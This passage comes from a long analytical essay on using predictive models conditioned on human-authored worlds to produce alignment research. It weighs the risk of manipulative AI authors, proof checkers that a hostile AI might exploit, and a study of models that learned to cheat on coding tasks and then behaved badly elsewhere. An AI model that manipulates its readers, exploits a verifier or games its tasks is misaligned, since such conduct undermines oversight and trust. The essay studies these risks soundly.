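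The reply therefore answers the objection that self-prediction is always harmful, but it doesn't show how to keep the process on a safe path. Replacing the trained model with a whole society does not help much either. In the discussion of *Conditioning Generative Models*, one reader suggested that people in the predicted world could run predictions too, but only for parts of the problem, creating an HCH the size of the Earth. Someone replied that a world with enough computing power to do this would probably not restrict chips carefully enough, so somebody else there would build an unsafe AI.

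### Computation and fidelity

Even a safe condition might require more computation than any model can do. One reader of *Conditioning Generative Models* doubted that a model could simulate the years from 2000 to 4000. The reader argued that a detailed simulation might take thousands or millions of years to run, while a rough one would differ dramatically from what would really happen. The reader also asked what the model would need to simulate, from whole economies down to individual molecules. If the history only provides context for the textbook, the reader saw no reason why including it would be safer than asking for the textbook alone.

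Jermyn replied that he was using "simulation" loosely. The model would need a detailed account of how people think and a basic account of the physical world, such as the fact that human bodies are fragile, but would not need to track individual cells. He thought it plausible that models capable of quite sophisticated simulation would exist before AI became a serious threat. Elsewhere, he suggested that a model that works through history step by step would need twice as much computation to cover twice as many years, and that a cleverer model could take shortcuts.

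Shortcuts are not always possible. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) compares easy and hard Sudoku puzzles. In an easy puzzle, several people can fill in different squares at once. In a hard one, each square depends on others, so more people don't help much. More precisely, a problem is inherently serial if no circuit of reasonable width can solve it in a number of layers that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. Researchers widely believe that some problems computers can solve efficiently are inherently serial, but nobody has proved it.

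Very simple systems can have this property. Liu and colleagues describe Rule 110, in which eight rules determine each row of black and white cells from the row above. As far as anyone knows, there is no general way to find a distant row without working through most of the rows in between. Colliding billiard balls can reproduce any computation, including Rule 110, so predicting every physical system accurately is at least as hard as predicting Rule 110.

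The result doesn't rule out long predictions, because it concerns the hardest cases and an approximation may be good enough. A user who wants a textbook doesn't need exact predictions of the elections or weather in the year 3127. The research has to be predicted more precisely, since a theorem that depends on a false one may be worthless. If the only route to a result has a thousand difficult steps, the model has to work through most of them. If there is a shorter route, a model able to find it could probably do so when predicting ten years of a team's work, and the user would gain little by describing two thousand years instead.

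The model also needs room to write out its work. According to Liu and colleagues, a transformer, the design behind most current language models, can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps before it produces each piece of text. It can get past this limit by writing out intermediate steps and building on them. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the author of those steps must be trustworthy too, so the user must make sure the model is predicting a human's notes as well as the final paper. People may also divide a problem in ways that suit their own abilities better than the model's, which would waste some of the computation.

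### Predicted experiments

Scientists in a predicted world can run experiments, but the model supplies the results. Hubinger and colleagues stress that a predictor draws on its own beliefs about the world, not on other real worlds where the events happened. An instrument reading in the prediction is therefore the model's guess at what such an instrument would show.

Suppose someone had trained a predictor on all the physics published before 1887 and asked it for the result of that year's experiment to detect the aether. Most physicists believed the aether existed, so the model might well have predicted that the experiment would find it. If asked for another fifty years of physics, the model could then have refined a false theory, with each predicted experiment appearing to support it.

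Such guesses can still be useful, because a capable model might combine evidence from thousands of papers that no person has read together and predict a result that surprises experts. But a longer prediction adds no new measurements, and mistakes accumulate when later work depends on earlier results. If a model predicts 90% of experiments correctly and its errors are independent, it has about a 35% chance of correctly predicting all ten results in a research programme where each depends on the last.

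Mathematics is less affected, because a proof can be correct without any new observations. That is one reason Jermyn's textbook contains proofs. However, Hubinger and colleagues think that people know how to formally verify almost none of the results they want from a powerful AI. In the discussion of *A note about differential technological development*, one participant similarly argued that nobody can prove by deduction alone that a particular system is aligned, although proofs about more abstract questions may help explain how alignment works.

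The restriction on AI makes this worse for alignment research. Chips with fewer than 10,000 transistors are far too weak to run modern AI systems, so the researchers in Jermyn's example could not test their methods on those systems. If they could, the predicted world would no longer be free of advanced AI. Long predictions are therefore best suited to theoretical work, which is also the most likely to need many years of serial research.

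For other work, a user could stop the prediction at the first experiment that the rest depends on and run that experiment in reality. The result would be a real observation, so the next prediction could be conditioned on it without assuming an improbable event. The user would still have to wait for each experiment to finish, even if the programme needs ten in a row.

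## Testing how much a real model delivers as the request grows

An improbable condition is worth its risk only if it produces better work, and a user can test whether it does. Hubinger and colleagues suggest listing conditions from most to least likely, measuring output quality under each one, and stopping at the elicitation frontier, the point where quality no longer improves.

### Finding the elicitation frontier

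Suppose a user has 200 research problems with answers that the model has never seen, and a program that marks each attempt right or wrong. The model initially gives a natural world a probability of 99.99% (n = 0.9999). The conditions, their probabilities and the scores below are invented, and the last column is calculated from the worst-case formula.

| Condition | Natural probability (c) | Problems solved | Risk of a manipulative AI |
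|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary researcher writes the answer | 0.5 | 41% | 0.02% |
| The same researcher has an unusually good day | 0.1 | 52% | 0.1% |
| A leading team has a generous budget | 0.01 | 63% | 1% |
| The whole field is ten times larger | 0.001 | 63% | 9% |
| The field has already solved its main problems | 0.0001 | 62% | 50% |

This user should ask for the leading team, because asking for the larger field raises the risk from 1% to 9% without solving any more problems. The model already uses its full ability when it predicts the leading team, so asking for more brilliant authors can't improve the answers. Hubinger and colleagues accept that an overambitious request will often bring out the model's full ability, but they object that a more modest one would have done the same at less risk.

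A user of this procedure can learn that quality has stopped improving only by going past the frontier at least once. Smaller steps make this less risky. In the example, halving c from 0.01 to 0.005 would raise the risk to about 2% instead of 9%. But they also produce smaller differences in quality. With 200 problems, a score of 63% has a standard error of more than three percentage points, so a gain of two points could easily be chance.

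Measuring can also be more dangerous than using the result, because it can require many more outputs. If each output has a 1% risk of being written by a manipulative AI, 200 independent outputs have about an 87% chance of including at least one that is. As with majority voting, a program could handle the outputs so that nobody reads them, though that may not be enough. It would be safer to practise on models too weak to write anything dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues expect every method of elicitation to be safe on such models, but what a model can deliver changes as models improve, so a user has to repeat the measurements on each new one.

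The GPT-3.5 prompts from 2023 were an informal start on such a list. With an ARC heading, the model went from refusing to offer a full alignment solution to apparently attempting one. Hubinger and colleagues used the first sample from each prompt and set the model to choose its most probable words. They removed an example with a future date after further tests left them unsure the effect was real. They also tried some of the prompts on a version without further training, which mostly repeated itself. Nobody scored the answers, and Hubinger and colleagues point out that text presented as a solution to alignment may not be the model's best attempt at one.

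### Models that outplay the people they imitate

*Conditioning Predictive Models* treats the level of the predicted authors as a limit on the output. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, similarly states that imitation can bring a model up to the level of the person it copies but no further. Chess experiments show that this is not quite true when a model learns from many people.

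Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small language models on chess games from the website Lichess, written as lists of moves. The models never saw a board or the rules. One model learned only from games by players rated up to 1000, another from players up to 1300, and a third from players up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. The models limited to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their training data. The model limited to 1500 did not surpass its players.

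The improvement depends on a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, a model picks each move with the probability it assigns to a player picking it. At a temperature of τ, it raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the only two possible moves have probabilities of 60% and 40%, a temperature of 0.1 changes these to about 98% and 2%. Zhang and colleagues' best results came at 0.001, where the model almost always plays the most probable move.

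This works like a majority vote. Suppose many players each find the best move 60% of the time and make different mistakes the rest of the time. A model that imitates the players at a temperature of 1 also finds the best move 60% of the time, but one that always plays their most popular move finds it every time. Zhang and colleagues proved that when all the experts face the same situations equally often, a perfect imitator at a temperature of 1 cannot beat the best of them, because its expected score is their average.

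Most of the gain came from avoiding blunders in a few important positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning for the model limited to 1000 by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. Zhang and colleagues think the model limited to 1500 failed to improve because stronger players choose more similar moves, which leaves fewer random errors to cancel out. Random mistakes may explain more of the gap between players rated 1000 and 1500 than of the gap between players rated 1500 and 2000.

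Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's reach. In research, it is also unclear what the vote would be on, because choosing the most probable next word throughout a paper differs from choosing the conclusion most researchers would reach.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for other ways a model can outperform its sources. They invented a large network of facts about fictional people and places, simulated experts who each had some of the facts right, and trained language models on their writing. When each expert was right about only 20% of the facts but the errors were random, a model trained on 100 experts answered over 80% of questions correctly. When experts specialised, a model could reach nearly perfect accuracy even though each expert was right about only 1% of the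 facts. This required many experts who wrote mostly about their own subjects.

The experiment most like research tested a model on questions that no single expert could answer. For example, a question might ask where a song's writer was born, when one expert knows who wrote the song and another knows where that person was born. A model with a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) answered 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. Rewording the training paragraphs in more varied ways raised this to 37%, and letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to over 60%.

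Combining specialists' knowledge could be very useful, since many scientists never read work outside their own field. But a group of people can also vote, refer a question to a specialist or pool what they know, and the human ceiling already allows for an ideal group. All of these results are therefore below that ceiling. Exceeding it would require discovering new skills, which Abreu and colleagues say their framework does not cover.

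### Requesting a score above any in the data

Researchers who train AI systems to play games and control robots have tested something very close to an ambitious condition. They label records of past attempts with the final score, train a model to predict the actions given the score, and then request a high score. *Decision Transformer* (2021) popularized this method. Its model's scores closely followed the requested ones on several tasks, and in a few games, such as the Atari game Seaquest, the model could sometimes exceed the best score in the data.

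Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out when such requests succeed. With unlimited data, the model chooses actions according to Bayes' rule:

P(action | situation, score) = P(action | situation) × P(score | situation, action) / P(score | situation)

The model therefore repeats what past players did, but favours the actions that most often came before the requested score. This can produce very low scores when results depend on luck. Suppose past players split their choices equally between a safe action that always earns 0.99 points and a gamble that has a 1% chance of earning 1 point and otherwise earns nothing. If the user requests a score of 1, the model always gambles, because only the gamble ever produced that score, and so it earns 0.01 points on average.

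Brandfonbrener and colleagues also proved a limit on how far the average result can fall short of the request:

shortfall ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

Here H is the number of steps, each worth at most one point; ε is the chance that a step turns out differently from usual; and α is the probability of the requested score in the data. With 10 steps and an ε of one in a million, the shortfall is at most about 0.001 points if a tenth of the records reach the score, and at most about 0.1 points if one in a thousand does. The guarantee weakens in proportion to how rare the request is, as does the general bound on the risk of an AI author.

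If no record reaches the requested score, α is zero and there is no guarantee. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a request for a score far above those in the data as an extrapolation that the training objective does not constrain. Even when luck plays no part, useful examples can be too rare. In one problem that Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed, the number of records needed grows tenfold for every two extra steps, so 20 steps would require around ten billion records.

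Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested requests for scores higher than any in the training data, using a simulated walking robot. They compared the Decision Transformer with a simpler network called RvS. When most of the training records had low scores, RvS did well until the requested score approached the highest in the data, and then its performance fell sharply, while the Decision Transformer's performance stayed level.

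Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the Decision Transformer handled requests outside its training data by ignoring them. They tested this by merging the requested score with the description of the robot's position, so that the network could no longer ignore the score while still using the position. Its performance then also fell quickly when the requested score went beyond the training data.

This makes the elicitation frontier harder to find, because when quality stops improving, the model may have reached the limit of its ability or may have stopped responding to the condition. In the second case, a better-worded request could still get better output. To tell the two cases apart, a user could compare the outputs as well as their scores. If the text barely changes when the condition describes an extraordinary team instead of an ordinary one, the condition is probably having no effect.

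A user can also choose the requested outcome more carefully. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) traces the gambling problem to a mismatch between the success the user asks for and the result they care about. When the two match, asking for success gives a cautious improvement on past behaviour, and the main risk is that too little changes because the actions have little influence on success. For example, a request for a famous paper may favour bold claims that happened to attract attention, and if fame depends mostly on the author's reputation, it will do little to improve the research.

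These systems only learned to link actions to a number. A language model learns from far more information, which may include detailed explanations of why some research succeeds, so it might handle an unprecedented request better than a walking robot does. But the robot results are a reason not to assume that it will.

### Telling a model that it is an expert

The easiest way to ask a model for better work is to tell it that the text's author is an expert. Recent tests suggest that this usually achieves little. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) found that expert descriptions usually either improved performance or made no significant difference, but irrelevant details in them sometimes lowered performance by almost 30 percentage points. The remedies they tried worked only for the largest and most capable models.

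The effect of an expert description depends on the task. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), every version of the description reduced accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and the shortest reduced it least. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks, long descriptions helped in five of eight categories, including science and reasoning.

*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) covered 1,140 open-ended questions, 38 expert roles and six subject areas. The roles made little difference overall, although they changed the style of the answers considerably. They helped most with advice in fields such as medicine and psychology. The answers were rated by AI judges, which, according to the paper, may prefer long answers and professional vocabulary. A user who relies on such a judge to find the elicitation frontier could mistake a more impressive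 style for better research.

The small effects have at least two possible explanations. Developers already train chatbots to answer as well as they can, so their answers to ordinary questions may already be close to the best they can give. Or the label may be weak evidence, since anyone can claim to be an expert. Jermyn's prompt with 132 completed proofs gives a model much better reason to predict the work of a strong mathematician than the words "you are an expert" do, but these studies did not test evidence of that kind.

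The sensitivity to irrelevant details is worrying for longer conditions, because a description of a predicted institute might include names, places and political events that have nothing to do with the research but still affect its quality. The user should therefore try several versions of each condition before deciding that a less likely world produces better or worse work.

### Asking old models for later discoveries

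Researchers can test discovery more directly by training a model only on text from before a certain date, then asking it for something that people discovered later. They can check its answer against the known discovery. *Introducing talkie*, the announcement of a model trained on text from before 1931, proposes this test. Its examples are Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and Chester Carlson's 1942 patent for xerography, the process behind photocopiers. It also repeats a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

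A user can't run this test by telling a modern model to forget everything after 1930. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge, especially knowledge only indirectly connected to the question. A modern model asked to invent the photocopier may reproduce Carlson's solution while writing in the style of the 1920s.

Even training on old text takes care, because later knowledge can get in through wrong dates, modern introductions to old books or the software that reads scanned pages. The Talkie team avoided reading scans with modern AI systems, which can insert present-day facts. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a check for such leaks that uses questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A model that can recall events from after its cutoff has probably been trained on some later text. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900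 Only)* describes a smaller model for testing discovery in physics. It mentions that the standard version of the base model includes some data from after 1900, so the developer built a separate version without that data.

The same developer planned a final stage of reinforcement learning for discovery, in which training rewards successful attempts. This could introduce another leak, because if whoever scores the attempts already knows the right theory, the rewards can guide the model towards it even though the text never mentions it. The wording of a question can also leak the answer. For example, asking for a way to copy documents using static electricity gives away much of Carlson's idea.

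A failure would be hard to interpret, because these models are small and have learned from much less text than the best modern ones. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Its official page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, also offers a modern model with the same design and amount of training computation. Comparing the two on problems that don't depend on modern knowledge could show how much of a failure is due to Talkie's general weakness.

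A success would be the best evidence so far that a predictor can output research beyond anything in its training text. It would show that a short forecast of human research can contain real discoveries, which the proposal depends on. It wouldn't show that the model can exceed the human ceiling, since people made all these discoveries within a few years of the training cutoff.

The researchers would also have to count the wrong answers. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) notes that discoveries are by definition absent from the training data, as are hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that models produce. The paper describes a small frontier of reasonable conjectures surrounded by a vast number of falsehoods, and proves that even this frontier doesn't fully separate discoveries from hallucinations. If a model proposes a thousand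 theories and one is relativity, a modern physicist can pick it out immediately, but a physicist in 1911 would have had to test them.

### Whether reinforcement learning leaves a predictor

The models people use today have usually had extensive reinforcement learning after learning to predict text. Whether conditions still work as described depends on what this training does. Hubinger and colleagues think it may be another way of adding a condition, but they are unsure whether "predictor" is still the best description of the resulting models.

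The main argument that it can be comes from Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Developers often reward a model for good outputs while penalising it for moving too far from the original predictor. If r(x) is the reward for an output x, and β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible result of this training is

new probability of x = original probability of x × e^(r(x)/β) / Z

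where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This has the same form as Bayes' rule. The original model supplies the starting probabilities, and the reward acts like evidence that the output is good.

The formula also shows how demanding such a condition can be. Suppose a good output earns a reward of 1 and any other earns 0. With β at 0.5, training makes good outputs about seven times as likely relative to the others. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, so good outputs that originally appeared once in 22,000 attempts now appear about half the time. The developers have effectively made a very improbable request without writing an unusual prompt. If a manipulative AI's text would earn the same reward as a human researcher's, training raises the probability of both by the same factor.

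The argument describes the ideal end point of training, which real training may not reach. It also depends on the penalty, without which the best strategy is to produce whatever earns the highest reward, however unlikely the original model was to write it. According to *What Broke & Why*, going further is attractive because imitation can teach anything people can demonstrate, but not what they can only judge. Reinforcement learning can use those judgements to reward work that nobody could have demonstrated.

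Experiments have produced conflicting evidence on whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models before and after this training. The trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but the original models solved more when given many attempts per problem. This suggests that training mostly made existing good answers more likely, as conditioning would. *ProRL* (2025) reported that longer training on more varied tasks let a model solve some problems that the original failed no matter how many attempts it had. Heavy training may therefore add abilities that no prompt could have drawn from the original predictor.

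A model can gain abilities in this way and still behave by predicting what a character would do. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* (2026) argues that models learn to simulate many characters from text, and that further training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Part of the evidence comes from models that learned to cheat on programming tasks and then behaved badly in unrelated situations. This fits the idea that training selects a character, because someone who cheats is more likely to be malicious in general. The wider bad behaviour largely disappeared when the training instructions explicitly asked for cheating, since following an instruction to cheat is much weaker evidence of bad character. Anthropic leaves open how complete this account is, and whether a model might also have goals outside the character.

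Even if the account is right, the selected character is an AI assistant, not a human researcher. A user who asks a current chatbot for its best work is therefore asking for an AI's work, which predicting an AI-free world is meant to avoid. Telling the chatbot to write as a human scientist may change only the character that the assistant is playing. To test the original proposal, the user would have to look for the elicitation frontier in a model trained only to predict text, which may be harder to direct and less capable than the chatbot built from it.

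## Deciding whether to accept the limit or use a stronger system

A user who wants only human work has to give up the strongest AI systems available. A pure predictor may be less capable than a chatbot built from it, and predicting only people limits its output further. Whether this loss of capability is acceptable depends on what work the user needs and what other people do with stronger systems in the meantime.

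### The competitiveness argument

In AI safety, a method is competitive if people who use it don't fall far behind those who don't. Hubinger and colleagues consider separately how hard the system is to build and how much it can do once built.

They thought predictors would do well on the first part. Language models were already the most capable general AI systems in 2023, and developers used the vast majority of training computation to predict text. If later training only works like a condition, a developer can keep it and choose the conditions more carefully. If it turns the predictor into something else, the developer has to stop or substantially change that training, and may end up with a weaker model. Experiments since then have not settled which is closer to the truth.

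Hubinger and colleagues think their case is weakest in the second part, because they rule out all work that only an AI could do. They consider this tolerable if the first models able to transform society can do their most important work, including helping to align the next models, without exceeding the human-level limit.

Real models have uneven abilities rather than a single level that rises over time, so how much someone loses by accepting the limit depends on the field. If a model is above the human-level ceiling in mathematics but still below it in judging whether an AI system is safe, someone who accepts the limit loses a lot in mathematics and nothing in judging safety.

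Whether the limit is acceptable also depends on the type of competition. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes performance, cost and date. In one of its scenarios, a single AI system improves so suddenly that whoever builds it first controls the future. A project whose system is twice as capable and half the price still loses if it takes 100 days longer. A limited predictor that is available early could be very valuable then. In another scenario, billions of AI agents gradually take over the economy over several decades. The date hardly matters there, and the designs with the best combination of performance and cost win, so a permanent human-level limit would be a severe handicap. The proposal therefore makes more sense for a short transition than for permanent use.

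Predicting a human assistant also has a commercial drawback. If a customer asks the assistant whether it is an AI, the accurate prediction is "no". Hubinger and colleagues suggest having a second model rewrite the answers as if they came from an AI, or predicting people who are pretending to be AIs. They warn that such conditions may be strange enough to make an AI author more likely.

### Reasoning as a person would

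Even below the ceiling, a predictor may do worse than an AI that plans for itself. One reason is that a model has limited computation for each piece of text, and some of it goes into predicting synonyms, grammar and formatting, which don't affect the quality of the research. Hubinger and colleagues expect this loss to be small. A good predictor has to prioritize how it uses its computation anyway, and the user can specify the format and style in the condition so the model has less to predict.

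They are more worried about the notes a model writes while working through a problem. Suppose a model can check a thousand cases without a mistake but often loses track of a long geometric argument. A mathematician would probably avoid checking the thousand cases and look for the geometric argument. A model predicting that mathematician's notes would do the same, and so would attempt the kind of task it is worst at.

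The user could ask for a person who happens to have the model's strengths and weaknesses, but such a person sounds a lot like an AI. The user could instead ask for a person whose job is to divide up problems for an AI to solve. The author would then more likely be human, but the predicted world would probably contain the kind of AI the user wanted to exclude. Hubinger and colleagues regard this as a serious problem and have no full solution.

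### AI results in mathematics in 2026

The results that AI systems achieved in mathematics in late 2026 show how much a user might forgo by accepting the limit. On 6 October, OpenAI published results on 372 open problems from an unreleased model. The model fully solved 63% of them and solved special cases of another 27%. It had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it produced a result on about one in eleven. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates very roughly that this costs $100 to $1,000. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

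One of them brought mathematicians much closer to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros lie in a vertical strip, and the hypothesis is that they are all on its centre line. Until October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a narrowing sliver of the strip. OpenAI's model excluded them from an eighth of the strip on each side, using more computation than for its typical results. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens wrote that he had considered such a result complete science fiction.

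djbinder (2026) recounts in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, proved the full hypothesis about six weeks later, on 20 November, using the company's internal Claude models. djbinder also ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved within six months. Mathematicians had resolved fewer than that between 1992 and 2025, and never more than four in a year.

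Few of these results came from searching for a counterexample, a single exception that disproves a general claim. Leech and colleagues classify 21% of OpenAI's results as counterexamples. The share was similar among the AI results that djbinder counted, and slightly higher among human results of the past decade.

### Whether these results are above the human ceiling

A problem that real mathematicians have failed to solve for decades can still be below the human ceiling, which allows for an ideal group of people working for about five years. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge published no paper, only source code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. If one person can write 100 lines of Lean per working day, about 150 people could write the reported 17 million lines in five years, so the length alone doesn't make the claimed proof superhuman.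 It also doesn't show whether any group of people could have found the argument.

The methods are mixed evidence on whether people could have found these solutions. Roman Sauer, another mathematician quoted in *Proofs and Prompts*, found one of his favourite tricks in the solutions to two problems that seemed to have nothing in common. He was stunned and called the solutions deeply creative, but a team that included Sauer and the right specialists might have found the same connections. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz on the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which she had worked towards for years. She described its central construction as "some alien craziness" and still suspected that a more natural proof exists.

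Another of the October results suggests a limit on what a predictor of people would output. In 2007, Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could efficiently carry out any operation on its quantum bits, given a suitable source of ordinary yes-or-no answers. The model proved that it could. Aaronson writes that most researchers expected the opposite. An accurate prediction of those researchers' work might have included years of attempts to prove that a quantum computer could not do this.

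A request may stop being believable well before it reaches the human-level limit. If people resolved fewer than 32 of the top 100 problems in 34 years, the average problem had less than a 1% chance of being resolved each year, or about 5% over five years. If the natural probability (c) of a published human solution to one such problem is 5%, and the predictor initially gives a natural world a probability of 99% (n = 0.99), one request has about an 83% chance of yielding human work. The chance that 32 separate and independent requests all do so is only about 0.3%. At n = 0.9999, that chance rises to 94%.

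A user could therefore hope to get a few famous proofs from predicted people, or many if n is extremely high, while a user who gave the problems to OpenAI's model could try thousands of them. Accepting the human-level limit in 2026 means giving up a large amount of mathematics, even if people could eventually have found every result.

### What the mathematics means for alignment research

Most alignment research differs from these problems. Aaronson describes the people whose work AI has overtaken as those who cared about solving "crisply-stated problems". For such a problem, researchers know what they want to prove before they begin, and a program can check whether they have proved it. The formal statement of the October result on the zeta function is nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function. Nobody can write a comparable formal statement that an AI system will not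 deceive its users.

The results are also hard for people to understand. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without an AI's help, with unclear steps and often irrelevant citations. Mathematicians can tolerate this because Lean confirms the theorem while people work out why it is true. Readers of an equally unreadable alignment proposal would have no such confirmation, and would have to trust the AI that wrote it or another AI that explained it. Human-level text has an advantage here if it comes from people whose reasoning others can follow.

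The mathematics still matters for the theoretical part of alignment. Once researchers have reduced a question to a precise conjecture, a strong AI system may settle it in hours, so there is little reason to predict decades of human work on it. Moshkovitz imagines something similar for her field, which could be "heavenly" for people with creative ideas that AI helps them check and carry out. A predictor of people would then be most useful earlier, when someone has to find the right definitions.

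Hubinger and colleagues hoped that models would be useful for alignment before they exceeded what people can do. In mathematics, AI has already gone far beyond what any existing group of people achieved, while alignment is still unsolved. This weakens their argument but doesn't refute it, because AI agents have also made measurable progress on well-defined kinds of misbehaviour, and no one has shown that the remaining work needs more than human-level ability.

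### Predicting a plan or carrying it out

Suppose someone has a plan for making AI safer, such as a new research institute. They can carry it out, or they can ask the predictor for what the institute would have published if it had succeeded. In *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, prediction offers better odds when the plan's natural chance of success, c, is below 2 − 1/n. For a plan with a 30% chance of success, the worst-case formula gives these results:

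| Probability of a natural world (n) | Predict if c is below | Chance of success if the user predicts the 30% plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | never | 23% |
| 0.6 | 33% | 31% |
| 0.8 | 75% | 55% |
| 0.9 | 89% | 73% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 97% |

In 2022, Lucassen and Hubinger thought the real situation probably favoured prediction, unless developers had to use training data so recent that n fell below one half. That exception has become more plausible. A model trained on text from late 2026 can learn that AI companies have unreleased systems that prove famous conjectures. This makes a powerful hidden AI much easier to believe in, though it doesn't show that any of these systems is manipulative.

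Suppose a natural prediction is not as good as a real success and leads to one only with probability q, because the text leaves out something important or the model makes a mistake. Prediction is then better only if

c < q + 1 − 1/n

When n is 0.8 and q is 0.5, the threshold falls from 75% to 25%, so the user should carry out the 30% plan. The original rule strongly favoured predicting it instead.

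The rule also doesn't account for what happens after a failure. If a real institute achieves nothing, its founders may still have time to try something else, but reading a manipulative prediction is fatal under the worst-case assumption. Some real plans also allow no second attempt. Lucassen and Hubinger are particularly concerned about attempts to build a powerful AI to prevent others from building a dangerous one, since a mistake could kill everyone. For plans like that, it makes sense to compare the chances of success directly.

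### How much risk a shorter timeline justifies

In Lucassen and Hubinger's timing example, people have about an 8% chance of solving alignment before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. Solving alignment takes 35 years on average and AGI takes 25, each with a standard deviation of 5 years. The two times are independent and normally distributed, so the alignment time minus the AGI time is also normal, with a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1. People succeed if this difference is below zero.

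If predictions save five years of work, the mean difference falls to 5 years and the chance of success rises to 24%. Manipulation matters only when people would otherwise have succeeded, so a total manipulation risk of r leaves a chance of 24% × (1 − r). This is better than 8% if r is below about 67%. At n = 0.99, the risk from a single condition would reach that limit only if the condition's natural probability were as low as about 1 in 200.

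A risk of 67% sounds absurdly high, and it is acceptable only because the starting position is so bad. The same five years justify much less risk for people who are closer to a solution:

| Average time people need | Success without predictions | Success with five years saved and no manipulation | Highest manipulation risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 years | 8% | 24% | 67% |
| 30 years | 24% | 50% | 52% |
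| 25 years | 50% | 76% | 34% |
| 20 years | 76% | 92% | 17% |
| 15 years | 92% | 98% | 6% |

Someone whose estimate for the first column is off by ten years could therefore accept twice as much risk as they should. The spread matters as much as the averages. If both standard deviations are 10 years instead of 5, the chance of success in the original example is 24% without predictions and 36% with them, and the highest acceptable risk falls from 67% to 34%. The dates may also be correlated, because better AI could speed up alignment research. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance of success without predictions in the original example is only 2%.

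Nobody knows any of these inputs well. Published forecasts of AGI range from 2027 to around 2050, and alignment has no comparable record of progress from which to estimate when people will solve it. If AGI were five years away on average and alignment still 35, saving five years would raise the chance of success from about 1 in 90,000 to 1 in 5,000. The rule would then permit a 95% risk of manipulation, but the user would almost certainly fail either way and should look for a plan that delays AGI.

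The number of years saved is also a guess, which depends on how much of the work is serial, how well the model predicts research and how long people need to check the results. Lucassen and Hubinger recommend putting such estimates into a large spreadsheet, but they list the model's value of n among the things they don't know how to test safely. They also don't know how strongly the risks of different predictions are correlated, or whether a capable model would recognise the user's invented news reports as fakes. With inputs this uncertain, we can use the calculation to find which assumptions a decision depends on, but not to justify a 67% risk.

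### Machine-checked proofs

A user could accept text from an unknown author, rather than making sure that a person wrote it, but allow only text that a computer can check. If a proof in Lean is valid, the theorem is true regardless of what its author wanted. Nobody would have to read the proof, because the program that checks it could report only whether it is valid.

Formal proof checking is much more practical than it was in 2023. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of OpenAI's October results came with a complete Lean proof. Radar Digital's *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that more than 175,000 modules passed formal checks, including checks by two independent verifiers. Long, unreadable proofs are therefore not an obstacle in themselves.

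The main objection is still that almost nothing people want from a powerful AI has a formal statement to prove. Hubinger and colleagues add that a checking program may have flaws that a hostile AI could exploit, especially if a person later reads the output. Using two checking programs helps with the flaws they don't share. Someone must also confirm that the formal statement means what people intended, which would be far harder for a claim about an AI system's behaviour than for one about the zeta function. Proofs could therefore remove the human-level limit for only a small part of alignment research.

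### Worlds with aligned AI or augmented people

A user can also leave AI in the predicted world and ask that it be aligned, but the main objection is still that the user then needs a good idea of how to align it. Hubinger and colleagues think some progress is possible, since the condition could describe better cooperation, more testing or greater openness than exist in reality. It could also include news reports that a certain technique has worked, without explaining the technique in detail.

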